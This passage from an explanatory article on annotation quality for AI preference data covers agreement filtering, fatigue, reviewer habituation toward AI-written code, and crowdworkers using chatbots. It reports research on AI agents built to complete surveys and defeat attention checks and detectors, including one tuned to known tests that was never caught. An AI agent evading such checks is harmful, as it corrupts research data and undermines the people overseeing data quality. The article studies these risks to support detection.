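Filters based on behaviour can also flag attentive annotators who read slowly or use assistive technology, and there seems to be little research on this risk. In the earlier 600-word comparison, a limit of 350 seconds flagged almost 4% of attentive annotators' labels as too slow. It would flag about 35% for someone who needs twice as long, perhaps because they are reading in a second language. A blind annotator who uses a screen reader moves through the text with the keyboard, so the log may show no mouse movement. If they listen at high speed, they may also seem to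 answer too fast. Discarding these people's labels is unfair to them and leaves the reward model with less information about what they find helpful.

### Filtering until annotators agree

*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* collected five labels per tweet on how long the tweet's author would stay in a city. In each batch, it estimated every worker's competence with MACE, discarded all labels from the lowest-scoring worker, and measured agreement again. It repeated this until Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68.

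That figure is a poor measure of how reliable the workers were, because the procedure continues until agreement is high. Suppose three workers understand a question one way and two understand it another way. Two workers from the same group agree 90% of the time, and two from different groups agree 50% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

| Workers left | Average agreement | Agreement above chance |
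|---|---|---|
| All five | 66% | 0.32 |
| Four (one of the minority removed) | 70% | 0.40 |
| Three (both removed) | 90% | 0.80 |

The score passes 0.6 only after all of the minority's labels have been removed. Removing them doesn't make any remaining label more accurate, and if the minority understood the question correctly, it makes the dataset worse.

The tweet study also had AI models label the same tweets, and the final human and AI labels matched only 36% of the time. The researchers found that a common cause of mismatches was judging the stay at a particular place, such as a church, instead of in the city as a whole. Filtering for agreement would keep people who shared this mistake.

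Reporting agreement after filtering is fairly common. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes two earlier studies that kept only the sentences on which most annotators agreed. In one of them, kappa rose from a range of 0.10–0.51 to 0.35–0.67. Wang and colleagues, to their credit, report kappa both before and after filtering. It rose from 0.489 to 0.878, which they describe as evidence of good reliability.

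Removing items on which annotators strongly disagree can also inflate agreement in later studies of the same dataset. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong ratings from some annotators predict another annotator's choice, using HelpSteer3, the successor to Wang and colleagues' dataset. When the other annotators agreed on the better answer and their ratings averaged more than 1.5 out of 3, the remaining annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases. If HelpSteer3 excludes items whose ratings are more than two points apart, as its predecessor did, this result was guaranteed. An average above 1.5 requires at least one rating of 2 or 3, and because the scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, the mildest rating for the other answer is −1, at least three points away.

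### Limiting the damage

Keeping every label distorts the data too. If 90% of careful annotators prefer A and a fifth of all labels are random clicks, only 82% of the labels will favour A, so the minority will appear to be 18% instead of 10%. Careless habits such as choosing the longer answer are worse because the errors they cause consistently favour one kind of answer. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training performed much worse as the share of reversed labels grew.

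The safest filters use evidence that doesn't depend on which answer the annotator chose, such as a record that half of an answer never appeared on screen. Easy gold questions are also fairly safe. Personal cut-offs for slow or unusual behaviour are fairer than one limit for everyone. The developer should ask about assistive technology before interpreting a missing mouse record.

Before removing an annotator, the developer can check whether doing so would change the results. *VEATIC* (2023), a dataset of emotions in videos, had one annotator who agreed only weakly with the rest. The average ratings with and without this person correlated at 0.999, so the researchers kept the annotator in case the dissenting ratings reflected a valid alternative view.

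If removal changes the results, the developer should compare it with removing the same number of annotators at random, and check whether the filter flags some groups more than others. Any report should give the share of labels removed and the agreement before and after filtering. The developer should also test the final model on a random sample of unfiltered items. Otherwise the test will leave out the same hard and disputed items as the training data, and the model will look better than it is.

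## Fatigue, habituation and answers written by AI

A developer may test a reliability signal in March, find that it picks out bad labels, and still rely on it in September. By then the annotators may have become tired or careless, worked out what the interface records, or started copying answers from a chatbot. Any of these changes can make the signal stop working without an obvious change in the logs.

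### Fatigue within a session and over months

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looked for fatigue in CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that 2,571 crowdworkers gave to small pictures. Each worker labelled 200 pictures in a row, with 10 attention checks mixed in, and average accuracy was 94.9%. Eighteen workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the last 100 pictures than on the first 100. If every worker had average accuracy throughout, chance alone would produce a drop that large in only about one of the 2,571.

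Nine of the 18 participants passed the attention checks. One of the nine got 9 of the 10 checks right, even though their accuracy dropped to about 15% for about 20 pictures in the middle of the session before recovering. When ten checks are spread over a whole session, only about one falls in any stretch of 20 pictures, so they can easily miss a short lapse.

Still, 18 workers are less than 1% of the total. Fatigue may matter more in longer or harder work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. But when Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist using the fluctuations of a real department's working week, the changes were too small to affect which cases should go to the radiologist and which to an AI model. They had to exaggerate the changes to test their method. Mortágua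 (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, reduced labelling errors by accounting for annotators' fatigue, but simulated the annotators and assumed that fatigue lowered their performance by 2% or 4%.

The evidence on longer periods conflicts. Hata and colleagues examined nine million labels from Mechanical Turk and found that workers' quality was very stable over weeks and months. Some people whose work was getting worse may have quit, which would hide part of any decline. But in Abdulmumin and colleagues' tweet-labelling project, agreement among the three annotators fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

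The average run of identical labels in that project also grew, from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers regard as a sign that annotators were labelling without much thought. But run length also depends on how common each label is. The final dataset is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which in random order would give an average run of about 1.6. An even split between neutral and negative, with no positive labels, would give 2.0. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore lengthen the runs even if the annotators were as careful as before.

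### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Habituation is slower than fatigue. Someone who keeps checking work that turns out to be fine may gradually stop looking closely. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this among 400 programmers who reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub, a website for sharing code. For each change an agent proposed, a reviewer could approve it, request changes or only comment. The study covered 11,429 reviews over seven months, and the researchers divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest.

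| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments (notes on particular lines) per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but the agents' code may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which changes they could trust. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they had to test these explanations indirectly.

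The typical size of the proposed changes stayed the same, so reviewers weren't approving more because the changes were getting smaller. But changes of the same size can differ greatly in quality. If the code had improved, everyone's approval rate should have risen at the same time, but the researchers found that approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date. This evidence is weak because a reviewer's experience and the date increase together, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

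Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general. This fall doesn't help distinguish habituation from better AI code, since either would raise approval only for AI code.

The researchers rely most on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56), which suggests that they were inspecting the code less. But people also write fewer comments on code they approve. If approvals never came with inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout, the rise in approvals alone would reduce the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. Real approvals sometimes include comments, so the true effect of the rise is probably smaller. A fairer test would compare early and late comments only on code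 that the reviewer didn't approve.

The reviewers approved more and wrote less, but they may not have missed more faults. A project could check this by planting known faults at a steady rate and counting how many each reviewer catches, or by tracking bugs in approved code. Planting faults also works for annotators who check AI output, with the planted faults serving as gold questions.

Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. How long a run should trigger an audit depends on the reviewer's usual approval rate. Ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tries for someone who approves 40% of changes, but about a third of the time for someone who approves 90%.

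### A control chart for each annotator

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, compares an annotator's recent work with their own earlier work. Suppose an annotator answers 50 gold questions a week, drawn at random from a large pool, and gets 90% right in the first few weeks. If nothing changes, the weekly score should nearly always stay within

$$p_0 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = 0.90 \pm 0.127$$

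where p₀ is the starting accuracy and n is the number of questions. A week with 38 or fewer right answers falls below the lower limit. This happens to a steady annotator about once in 310 weeks. With 100 annotators, that still means a false alarm about every three weeks.

The chart is slow to detect a gradual decline. An annotator whose accuracy has slipped to 82% falls below the limit in only about one week in five. The developer can also add up small shortfalls from week to week:

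$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 43.5 - x_t)$$

Here x_t is the number of correct answers in week t. The 43.5 is set slightly below the expected 45 so that ordinary bad weeks don't build up in the total. A total above 8 is a warning.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 50 | 46 | 44 | 45 | 43 | 42 | 41 | 42 | 41 |
| Running shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 8.5 |

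No single week comes close to 38, but the running shortfall passes 8 in week 8. With these settings, false alarms are about as rare as on the simple chart.

The developer can draw similar charts for self-consistency, the logarithm of response time or the share of answers an annotator approves. If every annotator's line moves in the same week, the items or instructions have probably changed. Showing items in random order makes it less likely that a run of hard items will be mistaken for fatigue.

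In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying. For papers from 2026, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, and the annotator labelled the batches on different days, which suggests a change of standard between days rather than fatigue. The 80 hidden repeats couldn't confirm this, because the annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none the other way, which is too few to rule out chance.

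Developers have to plan for such checks in advance. Most widely used preference datasets lack both deliberate repeats and time records, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

### Annotators who know what is measured

Annotators can also change their behaviour because they have worked out what the developer checks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found social networks where people exchange tips on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale.

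Most of the signals in an interface log are easy to fake. Annotators can wait out a minimum response time or claim to be certain of every label. Claiming certainty costs them little even when payment rewards honesty. Under the earlier scheme, which pays a dollar minus the Brier penalty, someone who is right 80% of the time expects to earn 84 cents per gold question by giving honest ratings and 80 cents by always claiming certainty.

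Annotators who share answers quickly learn most of a small set of gold questions. If the pool has 100 questions and each annotator sees a random 20, five annotators will together have seen about 67 different questions.

| Signal | Cheap way to fake it | What makes faking harder |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Wait before submitting | Recording how long the item was in view, which helps only a little |
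| Confidence rating | Always claim to be certain | Comparing ratings with accuracy on gold questions |
| Self-consistency | Follow a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer | Gold questions on which the rule fails |
| Gold questions | Share the answers | New questions that look like ordinary items |

Accuracy on new gold questions is the hardest signal to fake, because the annotator has to answer correctly without knowing which items are being checked. Until recently, the easiest way to do that was to read the items, but it can now be easier to have an AI model answer them.

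Many workers probably don't adjust their effort to the checks. Hata and colleagues varied the quality threshold for accepting work. Workers above the threshold kept to their usual quality instead of doing the minimum, and those below it tended to leave. However, the experiment dates from 2016, before workers could use chatbots to do the task.

### How many workers use chatbots

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. Nearly all of the 44 had expected this, and most had taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. 57% excluded the AI-written answers, while 14% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to help fill in the survey.

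The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed AI use, not the share of workers who used it. It could be too low, because researchers miss cases, or too high, because researchers who had encountered the problem were more likely to respond.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) estimated the share of survey workers who used AI. In the summer of 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and logged typing, copying and pasting. They counted participants as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or if their copying and pasting suggested they had taken text to a chatbot and brought back its answer. They identified 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk as suspected users. They could not confirm who had used AI, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, so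 some may have been the same people or groups working together.

Speed didn't help identify the suspected AI users. They took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 64% of the researchers who had noticed AI use had taken unusually fast work as a sign of it. A simple comprehension question worked better. Only 67% of suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though chatbots can easily answer it. Xu and Malkin suggest that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

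Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When researchers asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Apparently, some people do the task badly when they can't use a chatbot.

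Copying and pasting are also imperfect evidence of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In Xu and Malkin's study, 31% did so at least once, but many of them didn't meet the stricter test for suspected AI use.

### AI agents that complete whole surveys

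An AI agent can also do the entire task without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that takes on an invented personality, remembers its earlier answers and fills in online surveys. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. These checks were designed to catch people who don't read, so they rarely catch a language model, which processes every word.

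The text of the answers doesn't reliably reveal an agent either. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing methods could detect answers written entirely by AI and some that AI had revised, but did little better than chance on surveys completed by agents with a personality. Comparing patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average area under the curve for agents from 0.61 to 0.75.

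Tests of how a respondent uses the interface have worked much better. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. Of the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, while commercial agents with simple instructions always did. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

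Outside experts also built agents to beat the tests. Six agents came from designers who didn't know the tests, and all six failed. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, was never caught. However, it took 22.5 minutes on average and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to vary their tests, and doubt that such agents are common.

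The cost argument is weaker for annotators with specialist knowledge. An expert paid $50 an hour would earn about $6.80 in the 8.2 minutes people needed for this survey, which is more than the agent cost. Other agents are far cheaper. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost of fake responses from Westwood's agent at five cents each.

Comparisons of chatbot responses also provide less evidence for these tests. The most effective test examined how the respondent typed, but a comparison requires only a click. Asking for a short written reason on some items would restore that evidence, though the test would still miss a person who reads a chatbot's verdict in another window and clicks the same answer.

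The record of an annotator who uses a chatbot to answer may look excellent. They get the gold questions right, probably give the same answer when a question is repeated, and take a plausible amount of time. If two annotators consult the same chatbot, they also agree with each other, and the Dawid-Skene method will count their shared errors as evidence that both are accurate.

### What recruitment platforms do

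Mechanical Turk and Prolific prohibit workers from using AI or automated tools to complete tasks, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Prolific also offers "authenticity checks" that look for agents, and promises customers twice their money back for participants it flags. Gordon (2026) reports in *Authenticity checks* that the agent check was 100% accurate in Prolific's own tests.

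Prolific then funded a larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, with 5,200 respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's tool flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 providers and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were mostly poor, which suggests that they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than capable AI agents.

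In a trial, Prolific's tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The trial included only five kinds of agent, one of them Prolific's own, so it doesn't show how well the tool catches others. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't let them test the tool, and he noted the company's financial interest. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up different risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

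The three estimates for Mechanical Turk (84%, 41% and 16%) differ partly because they measure different things. Xu and Malkin mainly counted people who seemed to paste in AI text, while the other two studies looked for automated respondents. All three studies found far more suspicious work on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific or the other main platforms they tested. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

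### Suggestions that steer annotators

Developers sometimes show annotators an AI's suggested label to save time, and the annotators can accept or change it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested such suggestions with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, and some saw the suggested themes already highlighted.

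| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's score against the majority labels (1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions made people more confident but didn't save time, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality may explain some of the delay. The share of people who failed basic comprehension questions hardly changed, so those questions didn't reveal that the suggestions were affecting the labels.

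The suggestions may have improved the labels by pointing out themes that people had overlooked. The study can't rule this out, because the questions have no agreed right answers. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama, another language model, Llama's score against the resulting labels rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models agreed with each other less well (0.62). Each set of labels had moved towards the model that supplied the suggestions, so it looks more like the suggestions steered people than helped them all find the same truth.

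This can change the conclusions drawn from the data. Without suggestions, the majority labels included only four quotes in which people said they had based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 with GPT-4's text suggestions. A developer who evaluated GPT-4 against the assisted labels would also rate it much higher than one who used the unassisted labels, because the assisted labels partly came from GPT-4.

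High agreement is poor evidence of independent judgment when annotators see the same AI suggestion. Suppose two annotators know nothing about a two-choice question. Each accepts the AI's suggestion 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random. They will agree 82% of the time, as often as two independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time.

A developer can measure how much AI suggestions affect annotators' labels by hiding the suggestions on a random sample of items and comparing the labels. Two annotators guessing at random between two labels would agree on only 50% of the items in that sample. The developer can also ask annotators for their own label before showing the suggestion, then record both the first answer and any change. This takes longer, but the first answers can show whether annotators agree independently.
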